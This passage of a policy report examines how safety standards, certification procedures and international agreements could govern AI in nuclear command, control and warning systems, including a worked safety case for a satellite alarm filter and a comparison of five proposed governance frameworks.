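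Airliner software follows DO-178C, which the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011. Developers give each program a level from A to E based on what its failure could do to the aircraft. At Level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, they must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C would suit the parts of NC3 that route messages or check codes, because engineers can write down in advance exactly what they should do. The aviation industry has been drafting a separate standard for machine learning.

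### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon's general method for managing hazards is MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, reduce the risk, and ask an official to accept whatever remains. The greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official has to be. For software, they replace probability with the amount of control the program has. When the possible accident is catastrophic, a program that acts without giving anyone a chance to intervene needs the most rigorous analysis and testing, while one that only supplies information for a person's decision needs less.

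That makes sense for a vehicle whose driver can look out of the window, but it fits nuclear warning badly, because the officers and the leader may see the attack only through software. A safety team could classify an alarm filter as "influential" and test it less thoroughly than a program that opens a silo door.

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, makes the safety standard MIL-STD-882E compulsory for designers of autonomous weapons. Designers must test against adversaries who adapt, look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and monitor the weapon after it enters service. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. If the algorithms or the operating environment later change substantially, the weapon needs both approvals again.

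But the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to leave out most warning and decision-support software. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-driven chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. For nuclear forces, this would put the software that informs a decision under the same rules as the software that carries it out. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and there is no public sign of a new version.

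The strictest rules apply to the weapons themselves. "Nuclear surety" is the American term for keeping them safe, secure and under control. The Pentagon's four surety standards call for positive measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, prevent deliberate use without proper authority, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and keep the weapons secure. For critical software, the Air Force also requires an organisation independent of the developer to search the program for anything that could contribute to an unauthorised or accidental launch.

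These rules work well for locks and launch sequences. But they do not cover a valid order based on a false warning, and neither do the Air Force's numerical limits. The rules for certifying nuclear command equipment may cover this case, but they are classified, so outsiders cannot check.

Developers may also use a language model to write ordinary code for nuclear systems, even if no AI runs in the finished software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Pentagon adopted rules for this in September 2026. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Each project must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets it used. Such a record would be just as useful for AI that runs in a warning centre.

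### Reactors and AI management

IEC 61513 adapts functional safety to nuclear power plants. Related standards rank control functions by importance and set stricter rules for the software that performs the most important ones. IEEE 603 requires a reactor's protection to keep working after any single failure. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC, examines how far such rules can apply to AI. The paper has no legal force and concerns civil facilities, but much of its reasoning would also apply to nuclear command.

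The regulators want an operator to start from the closest existing standards, identify where those standards do not fit the AI, and cover the gaps with other safeguards. They prefer the simplest technology that does the job. They know of no way to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and they believe that, for most AI systems, testing alone cannot provide significant assurance of safety. They also thought that standards for AI in the nuclear industry were unlikely to arrive soon.

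One of their examples shows how AI can add risk indirectly. A program analyses maintenance data for a turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts extra demand on its protection system, even though the program only dealt with the turbine. Similarly, a program that schedules maintenance for warning radars could lead to more faults that officers have to tell apart from attacks, though few people would think of it as AI in early warning.

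Other standards cover how organisations manage AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It has four parts: set responsibilities, identify the risks in context, measure them and act on them. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements for an organisation's AI policies and procedures, and outside auditors can certify compliance. IEEE runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme on the ethics of autonomous systems.

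These standards would help a military assign responsibility and keep proper records, but a certificate for good management would not show whether a particular program can tell sunlight from a missile. The Federation of American Scientists bases its assessment of nuclear command on three risks from NIST's work: fabricated output, automation bias and weak information security.

### Where learning breaks the assumptions

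Conventional safety engineering starts from a specification of what the software should do in each situation. A learned program has training examples instead, so an inspector using DO-178C would have no requirements to trace to the code. TR 5469 adds that engineers cannot separate one safeguard from another in such a program. If they add examples of sunlight to fix one kind of false alarm, they may also change how the program responds to real missile plumes.

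Measures of test coverage are also much less informative for many neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests have run every part of the code. Many neural networks perform the same sequence of calculations on every input, so a test on one picture can run all the code and show almost nothing about how the network will handle the next picture. Testers have to cover the range of possible inputs instead. TR 5469 calls for tests of every dangerous scenario and all reasonable variations of it. Nobody can list all the reasonable variations of a first strike, especially since there is no recorded example to work from.

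Even a program that never changes can become less accurate, for instance when a new satellite has a slightly different sensor or a rival changes its rocket fuel. Retraining can correct this, but the old version's test results then no longer apply to the program in service. The regulators warn that earlier confirmation of a system's performance can quickly become out of date when the system adapts to new data.

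A program's explanations of its answers are a poor substitute for a specification, because they may not describe the calculation that led to those answers. A program could highlight the part of an image that influenced its answer, but the highlighted area is an approximation. If a language model gives its reasons in words, it produces them in the same way as any other text. An officer could still find such an explanation convincing because it resembles what a colleague would say. A standard could require a program to show its raw data, which officers can check, and give no credit for explanations that developers have not tested against the program's behaviour.

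Functional safety also assumes that engineers can design a protective system to reach a safe state. For a reactor, that usually means shutting down and continuing to cool the core, but nuclear command has no clear equivalent. The regulators suggest using conventional software to restrict an AI component to outputs that are all safe. This would not work for an alarm filter, because "attack" and "no attack" are both dangerous when wrong. The closest thing to a safe state is to treat the warning as unconfirmed and wait, so a standard for warning software depends on a nuclear policy choice that engineers cannot make.

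### How engineers can compensate

Engineers can still limit the errors a learned program can make. They can define its operating conditions, such as the sensor types, seasons and viewing angles that their tests covered, and have ordinary software bypass the program outside those limits. This works for conditions that a simple program can measure, but it helps less with a new enemy tactic, which may fall within all the defined limits.

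People who did not build the program should test it, using data its developers have never seen. They also need to test it where it will be used. The regulators give the example of a vision program that monitors an auxiliary building for fire. If an operator moved it to a room full of safety equipment, the lighting and equipment would differ, and the earlier results might not hold.

Military approvals are moving towards more reuse of old results. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September 2026, forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That rule could be reasonable for a radio or a gun, but it is hard to tell in advance which changes to a machine-learning system are material, because a small amount of retraining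 can change its outputs in cases nobody thought to test.

In adversarial testing, a team tries to fool the program as an enemy would. Researchers have made image programs give wrong answers by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice, and by putting stickers on real objects. Developers can train a program on such tricks, but some of the published defences have failed against later attacks. TR 5469 also notes that an input designed to fool one model often fools others with a different structure, so two neural networks from different suppliers are poor backups for each other. A rule-based program connected to a radar would be a better backup for a neural network that reads satellite images, because it uses a different method and a different sensor.

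Version control and re-approval would guard against untested changes. Engineers would freeze the program, record its training data, and confirm before each shift that the approved version is running. After any change to the program, they would repeat the full set of tests, including those that seem unrelated to it. Directive 3000.09 requires this kind of testing for weapons. For a language model from a commercial supplier, the contract would also have to forbid updates made without notice.

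### A safety case for an alarm filter

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a defined use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. It should also record what would prove each claim wrong.

A machine-learning filter could, for example, examine flashes seen by infrared warning satellites and mark those it classifies as sunlight, fires or debris, so that officers deal with fewer false alarms. It would be able to move an alarm to a secondary list but not delete it. A simple rule-based program would send some alarms straight to the officers, regardless of the filter's output. These would include any alarm with three or more objects, any that a radar has also detected, and any that arises outside the tested conditions. The main claim would be that the warning system is at least as safe with the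 filter as without it, a test that French railway engineers apply to new equipment.

| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter works only in tested conditions | Tests of the rule-based check on sensor type, season and sun angle | An input from outside the limits that reaches the filter |
| It cannot hide an attack by three or more missiles | Simulated attacks with the filter set to reject everything | One such attack that does not reach the officers at once |
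| It recognises sunlight, fires and debris | Recordings that an independent team collected and kept from the developers | Much worse results with a new satellite or in another season |
| An enemy cannot easily fool it | Attacks by a team that knows the design | A cheap way to make a missile look like debris |
| Officers judge alarms at least as well as before | Drills with and without the filter, including some in which it is wrong | Officers who stop reading the secondary list or accept more false alarms |
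| The approved version is the one in service | A digital fingerprint of the program and an approval that expires | Any change without new tests |

The claim about hiding an attack has the best support because it does not depend on the AI. The testers assume that the filter gets everything wrong and check that warning of a large attack still reaches the officers. The claim that the filter recognises sunlight is weaker because it covers only recorded conditions.

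With this safeguard, the filter can spare officers a good deal of routine noise but may not help much with the rare alarm that could start a war. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 showed five missiles, so it would have bypassed the filter and reached Petrov as before. The engineers could raise the limit to six objects, but then a real attack with five missiles might end up on the secondary list. The filter could even make the rare alarm more dangerous if officers come to trust the system more. The drills in the fifth row would have to test for this over months rather than in one afternoon.

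A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A nuclear command could be tempted to make the same assumption, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice. The reviewers of the alarm filter would need access to the secret evidence, independence from the people who want the program, and the authority to reject it.

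### What standards bodies can do

Engineers from rival states already write documents together at ISO and the IEC. The national bodies of the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all belong to ISO. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted TR 5469 without changing the text, so at least one nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty shares a technical vocabulary for AI safety with the others. But India adopted it for industry, and it does not bind the Indian armed forces.

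Secrecy limits what these committees could do for NC3. People who know how a warning centre works usually cannot describe it to a committee that includes their rivals, and without them the committee may write tests that do not fit the real system. Many civil rules on AI also leave out military uses. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its supporting standards need not cover them. NATO can write military standards for its members, who trust each other with more information, but Russia and China would not be involved. Even the three nuclear regulators, which work closely together, say that one country's acceptance of an AI system will not necessarily satisfy the others.

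The easiest contribution for standards bodies to make would be a shared vocabulary. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the narrower terms. Nuclear command needs agreed definitions of a false alarm, an independent source and a material change. Standards bodies could also publish test methods, such as ways to measure the time a person has to reject a machine's assessment or to mix false assessments into a drill. A state could use these methods without revealing a radar's range or the contents of a war plan.

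Shared designs, however, carry two risks. If two rivals used the same alarm filter, each could search its own copy for weaknesses and exploit them in the other's. The filters could also make the same mistake at the same moment, a common-cause failure across a border. If both mistook an unusual reflection for an attack, each side's alert could seem to confirm the other's. Different designs in different countries are therefore worth keeping, even when one performs better in tests.

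Publishing test methods also carries some risk. A developer who knows the test data can train a program to pass, and an attacker who knows the pass mark learns what the test might miss. States could publish the procedure and keep the data and results secret. This would help each state find faults in its own systems but would not prove anything to a rival.

### Would standards speed up adoption?

A standard could make nuclear AI look respectable and easier for officials to approve, and there is some evidence for this worry. When the Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, it added a flowchart and a working group to guide developers through the reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense that the new version was helpful and imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The 2026 counter-drone memo goes further. It directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk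 of using a weapon, and it allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. That may be sensible when drones are attacking a base, but in nuclear warning an interim approval would give an unfinished program to people who might have only minutes to decide.

However, US Strategic Command already uses AI, even though there is no public standard for AI in nuclear command. Without one, an engineer who doubts a program has little to cite against a superior who wants to use it.

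The objection is strongest against a standard that every program can eventually pass with enough paperwork. TR 5469 avoids this with Class III, a category for AI that has no known route to acceptable safety. The civil regulators also accept that the consequences of failure may sometimes be so severe that using AI would be very hard to justify. A standard for NC3 could begin with a list of uses that nobody may submit for approval, such as judging an enemy's intentions or recommending a launch. For the remaining uses, it would have to name who can refuse approval, and it would have to forbid waivers on grounds of urgency, because commanders would most want them in a crisis.

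## What do the proposed frameworks contain, and where do they differ?

A technical standard protects people only if someone has to apply it and can reject a system that fails. In February 2025, thirty specialists from government, universities and think tanks met in Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that they knew of no agreed American guidance for judging where in NC3 AI should be used. They also saw an opportunity, because much of the American system is still too old to run modern AI, so its designers have time to decide where to leave it out.

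Five published proposals are meant to fill the gap. Two concentrate on what a government should do inside its own nuclear command, and the other three give more weight to what governments should promise each other.

### Procedures inside one government

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a framework that covers warhead maintenance as well as NC3, and names the American offices that should carry it out. Two Pentagon policy offices, Strategic Command, DARPA and the agency that maintains the warheads would write the framework together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it, testing how often a system generates false information, how it performs with real operators, and how well both withstand known attacks. Oversight would be stricter where a failure could affect escalation. DARPA and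 the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, in which senior defence and energy officials endorse military requirements and approve trade-offs.

The memo states precisely who does what, but it sets no pass mark and gives no office explicit power to reject a system. Strategic Command would help write and run the tests, then use the systems that passed. The memo does not call for reports to Congress, the public or other states.

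*A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, from the European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, is a checklist that any nuclear-armed state could use. It covers AI together with deepfakes, quantum technology, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons, because several of them could disrupt nuclear command at once. It sorts 14 risks into those that come from the technology, from the people who operate it and from relations between states. For each risk, it recommends measures and lists questions for the government to ask itself. For example, states should explicitly define the uses of a new technology and keep to them for its whole life, and officials then ask how well they monitor compliance. Other measures include backup systems that run in parallel, measurable signs that operators rely too much on a program, and fixed criteria for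 auditing automated decisions.

A conscientious official could find many gaps with this checklist. But the state assesses its own answers, and many of the questions are open-ended, such as how "robust and resilient" the backups are. The checklist also repeatedly calls for "thorough testing" without specifying how much.

Outside reviewers would make self-assessment more credible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for independent, periodic fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state, in which experts examine the whole nuclear enterprise for ways someone could use a weapon by accident or without authority. The initiative argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems largely behave as designed and that tests can validate them.

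### Promises between governments

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* with the Strategic Foresight Group in February 2025. It grew out of talks among experts from all of the P5 between 2022 and 2024, when official channels between the big powers had largely broken down. Under the framework, the P5 would begin with joint political declarations and work towards a global agreement. Each state would voluntarily audit the AI in its NC3 and develop fail-safes. The five would also draw up joint guidelines on safety and performance, and their senior leaders would meet at least once every two years.

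Private agreement among experts does not commit their governments. The proposal's most ambitious demand is "prohibiting offensive AI capabilities", but its published summary does not define the term. It could cover anything from software that plans strikes to software that looks for submarines, and a state is unlikely to sign before it knows which capabilities would be banned.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, has the broadest scope of the frameworks, including conventional weapons that use AI and could threaten nuclear forces. Governments would first identify which features of AI they find destabilising, then agree on principles and support them with domestic rules. Even in classified settings, regulators could copy the European Union's AI Act,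 which puts heavier duties on the suppliers of riskier systems. States could also regulate behaviour instead of equipment, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Each government would choose which of these measures to adopt. Su and colleagues consider a dedicated international forum unrealistic, and they name no body that would enforce the choices.

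The Arms Control Association wants "firebreaks", barriers in a command system that stop AI from setting off nuclear use or escalation without human approval. In a July 2026 speech, Daryl Kimball gave two examples: keeping early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, and not letting AI select targets, either for war plans or during a nuclear war. States would also report regularly on their AI tools to a standing group of government experts. In its September editorial, the association added independent audits to these proposals and said it preferred a binding agreement.

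These ideas are not yet a full design, and the association is developing a more specific list of options with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. They plan to test these in tabletop exercises on the American system, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, which describes the project, calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot". Kimball also asks states to give up prompt retaliation and declare that their weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. Both changes would reduce the danger from faulty software, but they would make the package much harder for governments to accept.

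| Proposal | Scope | Who must act | Main procedures | What outsiders would learn | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists (memo) | American NC3 and warhead upkeep | Named US offices | Tests of the software, its operators and its security | Nothing required | Internal, with no stated power to refuse |
| European Leadership Network (checklist) | AI and other new technologies in NC3 and nuclear decisions | Each state | Defined uses, fail-safe reviews, audits, training | Public pledges | Self-assessment |
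| Future of Life Institute | AI in the NC3 of the P5 at first | P5, later all states | Voluntary audits, fail-safes, regular meetings | Joint declarations, shared guidelines | Voluntary, with a global agreement later |
| Su and colleagues | NC3 and conventional weapons that affect nuclear stability | Nuclear-armed states, their regulators, other states | Risk tiers, safety standards, a shutdown mechanism | National declarations | Mostly domestic |
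| Arms Control Association | Warning, targeting and launch | Nuclear-armed states and legislatures | Firebreaks, no AI targeting | Regular reports to an expert group | Law, audits and ideally a binding agreement |

### The parts of a working procedure

No single proposal contains a complete procedure, but a government could assemble most of one from all five and from the work around them.

It would need an inventory first, because no one can assess a program without knowing it exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a roundtable of more than 60 people, provides a starting list of possible uses: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces and directing them. Each entry in the inventory should give the program's purpose, supplier, version and owner, and every system or office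 that receives its output. Listing the recipients would show, for example, whether an ordinary intelligence program's summaries end up in a nuclear briefing.

The entries are hard to classify because the name of a function is a poor guide to its risk. The federation's 2025 workshop report lists early warning among the "low-stakes" uses of AI, while its memo of the same month puts it among those with "significantly higher stakes". These ratings are easier to reconcile given that the workshop had in mind older, rule-based programs that merge streams of data, and the memo deals mostly with the risks of generative AI. Presenters at the workshop suggested the better test of asking whether the output feeds a rapid decision and whether a person can validate it. A state could classify each program by the worst result of a wrong answer, the time available to check it, and whether real data exist to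 check it against.

The official who approves a system should not be the one who wants it. On this point the Nuclear Weapons Council is a better choice than Strategic Command, although the Council is also responsible for modernising the arsenal. For the riskiest class, a government could require a second signature from a safety office outside the chain of command. That office would need the power to refuse, because an office that could only advise would be arguing against the "AI-first" strategy that the Pentagon adopted in January 2026 to speed up military use of AI.

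Approval should lapse when either the program or its use changes. A tool bought to schedule repairs might later be used to help decide which missiles go on alert, with no change to its code. The federation calls this "function creep" in its 2026 report and wants to prevent it. Adding a recipient to the inventory could automatically trigger a new review.

The same report recommends that the military, AI developers, national laboratories and outside experts share reports of incidents. Reports of near misses, such as a false assessment that an officer caught, would probably be the most useful. Many developers lack the clearance to read them, so the military would have to write a version with the sensitive details removed. Officers would also need to be able to report their own mistakes without losing their posts.

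Legislators get little attention in most of the proposals. Kimball calls for national legislation and "democratic oversight" but does not specify what form they should take. A legislature could demand a secret annual report covering the inventory, the incidents and every waived test. That might work in the United States, Britain, France or India. It would have little effect in China or North Korea, where the legislature does not check the military, so an international framework could not depend on it.

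Finally, a command needs a way to withdraw a system. Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism, modelled on a commitment that technology companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In nuclear warning, an enemy who managed to trigger the shutdown could leave officers without the information they need to detect an attack. The European Leadership Network therefore asks for parallel systems and manual procedures. Officers would also have to practise working without the software. Participants at the 2025 workshop heard that human skills decline as people come to rely on machines, so a command that went years without a drill might no longer be able to switch its software off safely.

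### Where the proposals disagree

The Future of Life Institute would start with the P5. A small group is easier to convene, and experts from these five states have already done some of the work. But Su and colleagues point out that the P5 format leaves out four nuclear-armed states. Two of them, India and Pakistan, fought for several days in May 2025. Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), and AI-generated deepfakes spread during the fighting. Kimball fears that talks among five states with such different arsenals could become "a formula for further inaction", and wants Washington to negotiate separately with Moscow and Beijing without waiting for the five-state talks.

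The order hardly matters for domestic procedures, because a state that tests its own warning software properly is safer even if none of its rivals do the same. It does matter for restraints that would require a state to give up some advantage, such as a limit on AI that tracks submarines, because few governments would accept one unless others did too.

The proposals are similarly split over whether to seek pledges or a treaty. Governments can make pledges quickly, but they can also drop them quickly. The first version of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 included human control over nuclear weapons, but that sentence was removed when the United States sought other countries' support. Kimball calls "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate. But Perry World House thinks that rebuilding the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work in a world of three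 nuclear "peers", and Su and colleagues expect states to resist blanket bans on capabilities.

Both sides have a point, but another general pledge would add little. In May 2026 Russia told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, and all of the P5 have now made similar statements. A specific promise would add more and would not need a treaty. For example, a state could announce which office approves AI for nuclear use and how often it reviews each system. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests another modest step, which is for states to publicly define their AI terms.

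Su and colleagues also propose a narrow rule, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They describe it as easily achievable because no such system is thought to be in operation. To stop states from evading the ban by relabelling their weapons, it might also have to cover autonomous vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms. That would make the ban harder to achieve, and Russia would have to give up its Poseidon underwater drone or argue that it is not autonomous.

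Such a ban would not cover warning and intelligence software. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is more concerned with AI that influences how leaders detect threats and judge an enemy's intentions. Banning AI from this whole process is difficult because much of it is already in use, so a broader rule has to rely more on procedures such as inventories and reviews. The two approaches are compatible, and Su and colleagues recommend elements of both.

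None of the five proposals demands a complete pause. They differ more over who must prove that a system is safe. The European Leadership Network wants states to pledge publicly to keep AI out of NC3 unless it is "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to install it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, is more favourable to adoption. Its *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how a conflict could escalate, since nuclear strategy means anticipating an enemy in largely unprecedented situations.

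The lack of precedents is also the problem with this argument, because nobody can check the model's forecasts against experience. The models are inconsistent, but they could still be useful well before a crisis if they suggested possibilities that planners had time to dispute. Participants in the 2025 workshop likewise thought that language models might suit training and war games, though they warned that the risks are poorly understood.

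The workshop report adds a requirement that a government, before installing AI, compare it with simpler technology and with changes in organisation or doctrine that might achieve the same benefit at less risk. Supporters and sceptics of AI could both accept this requirement.

### Buying software that merges satellite and radar data

Suppose the American military wants to buy a neural network that merges satellite and radar reports into a single picture. Officers currently take 90 seconds to compare two screens, and the network would take 10 (both figures are invented). *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated tools, so the purchase might look like a routine upgrade.

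The sponsor enters the program in the inventory, with the warning centre as its only recipient. Reviewers then ask for the comparison with simpler technology. A rule-based program that matches objects by time and position would take 40 seconds. It would save 50 seconds, compared with the network's 80, and engineers could trace every match. Many reviewers would end the review there and buy the rule-based program. But suppose the sponsor shows that it fails when there are many decoys, and the review of the network continues.

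The program goes into the highest class because a wrong answer could contribute to a launch, officers have little time to check it, and there are no recordings of a real attack. Testers run drills with 200 false alarms. Officers accept 4 of them as real when they use two screens, but 16 when they use the merged picture, because it hides disagreements between the sensors. After the supplier adds each sensor's raw report to the display, they accept 5. Reading those reports takes 30 seconds, so the officers now need 40 seconds in total, the same as with the rule-based program. The network's remaining advantage is that it copes better with decoys.

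Under the Federation of American Scientists' memo, the Nuclear Weapons Council could weigh that advantage against the remaining risk and approve the purchase. The European Leadership Network's pledge could lead a state to refuse it, since a neural network's matches are hard to explain. But each state decides for itself what "transparent" means, and a government that wanted the software could argue that the raw reports were enough.

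Suppose the council approves it. Some months later, after a satellite update, the program begins to count some objects twice. An officer notices and reports the error. The command goes back to the two screens for three weeks while engineers repair and retest the software. It can do so because every crew still practises the old method once a month.

A year after the purchase, the planners ask for a live feed so that their own AI can propose new targets during an attack. This adds a recipient to the inventory, so the program needs a new approval. The federation's memo would require strict tests but doesn't list forbidden uses, so the council could approve the link if the test results were good. The Arms Control Association would reject the link whatever the results, because it opposes AI in the selection of nuclear targets.

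Refusing the link is easier to defend, since no test can reproduce the attack for which the planners want it. Without the link, an officer could still read the positions aloud over the telephone, but an error in the merged picture could no longer turn into a list of targets without anyone noticing.

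## How can nuclear-armed states cooperate while they remain rivals?

Nuclear-armed rivals can cooperate through confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications and hotlines that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. A government can test its own warning software alone, but in a crisis it may need a rival to tell it within minutes that an intrusion into its network was an accident, or that the missile on its radar is a test. Most confidence-building measures are voluntary and come without inspections, so governments can agree on them when a treaty is out of reach, and can abandon them almost as easily.

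### What the Cold War measures did

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct teleprinter line the next year. It carried text instead of speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. The United States used the line during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation (War on the Rocks, 2026).

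A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war is the most relevant to AI. Both countries promised to keep improving their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each must also notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording does not depend on any particular technology, so the clause on interference could apply if an AI agent corrupted the data in an American warning centre today. But the agreement sets no threshold for reporting, so each government judges for itself which incidents are serious enough.

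The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with warships that collided or staged mock attacks on each other. One of its rules forbids crews to aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's passing ships. A captain can see a gun turret turning and know at once that the other crew has broken the rule, but nobody can observe a rival's software this way. Another main part of the agreement would be easier to apply to AI, which is that officers from the two navies meet every year to go over what went wrong.

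In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres that operate around the clock. Most of their traffic is routine, such as notices of missile tests, which keeps the staff in practice. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) describes how American officials used the centres on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that the US defensive posture was not aimed at Russia. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents.

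The United States and Russia once shared early-warning data at a temporary centre, but a more ambitious plan for a permanent one failed. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share the data in 1998. Over the New Year of 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the date, Russian and American officers watched the data together in Colorado. That June, Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent joint centre in Moscow. It never opened, because negotiators could not agree on taxes and legal liability, and then relations worsened. The temporary centre had been easier to arrange because both sides feared the same computer failure and the arrangement ended a few weeks after the New Year.

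Notice of a launch does not always reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after telling Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. If an AI program interprets the radar data, the people who run that program must also receive the notice.

### What the United States and China have agreed

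China was not part of these arrangements and has barely any like them with Washington, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. The two countries held talks on arms control in November 2023, but China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan. At a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mostly technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this mismatch as an obstacle to avoid next time.

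The clearest agreement between the United States and China came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments have published nothing as specific about nuclear weapons since. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), last reviewed in July, finds no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

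Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, and went further at a Washington summit in late September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, which kept the term "AI", the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "AI must be kept under human control".

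The US and China both confirmed the channel for AI incidents, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. But they did not say when it would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Trump had shown little interest in doing more, writing before the summit that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is".

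The two defence ministries are working on a separate track. In September the governments agreed to speed up work on a memorandum about military crisis communication, and a working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The AI channel grew out of talks led by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. A false missile warning produced by AI would concern both tracks, but nothing published so far shows which line an officer would use to report it.

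Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA found that no written statement issued after the talks included this agreement. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account describes only what Xi proposed and does not mention major military actions.

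Bessent's version would also apply to conventional operations, so it covers far more than the 2024 affirmation, but it is much weaker evidence of a commitment. It also leaves "major" undefined, so either government could argue that breaking into a network or moving missile launchers out of their garages does not count as major, even though either action could start a nuclear crisis.

Bessent said on 10 November that the new dialogue would advance in Shenzhen and that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models. As of early December, there is no public account of what the dialogue produced. Trump and Xi may meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

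### The Shenzhen declaration and the P5

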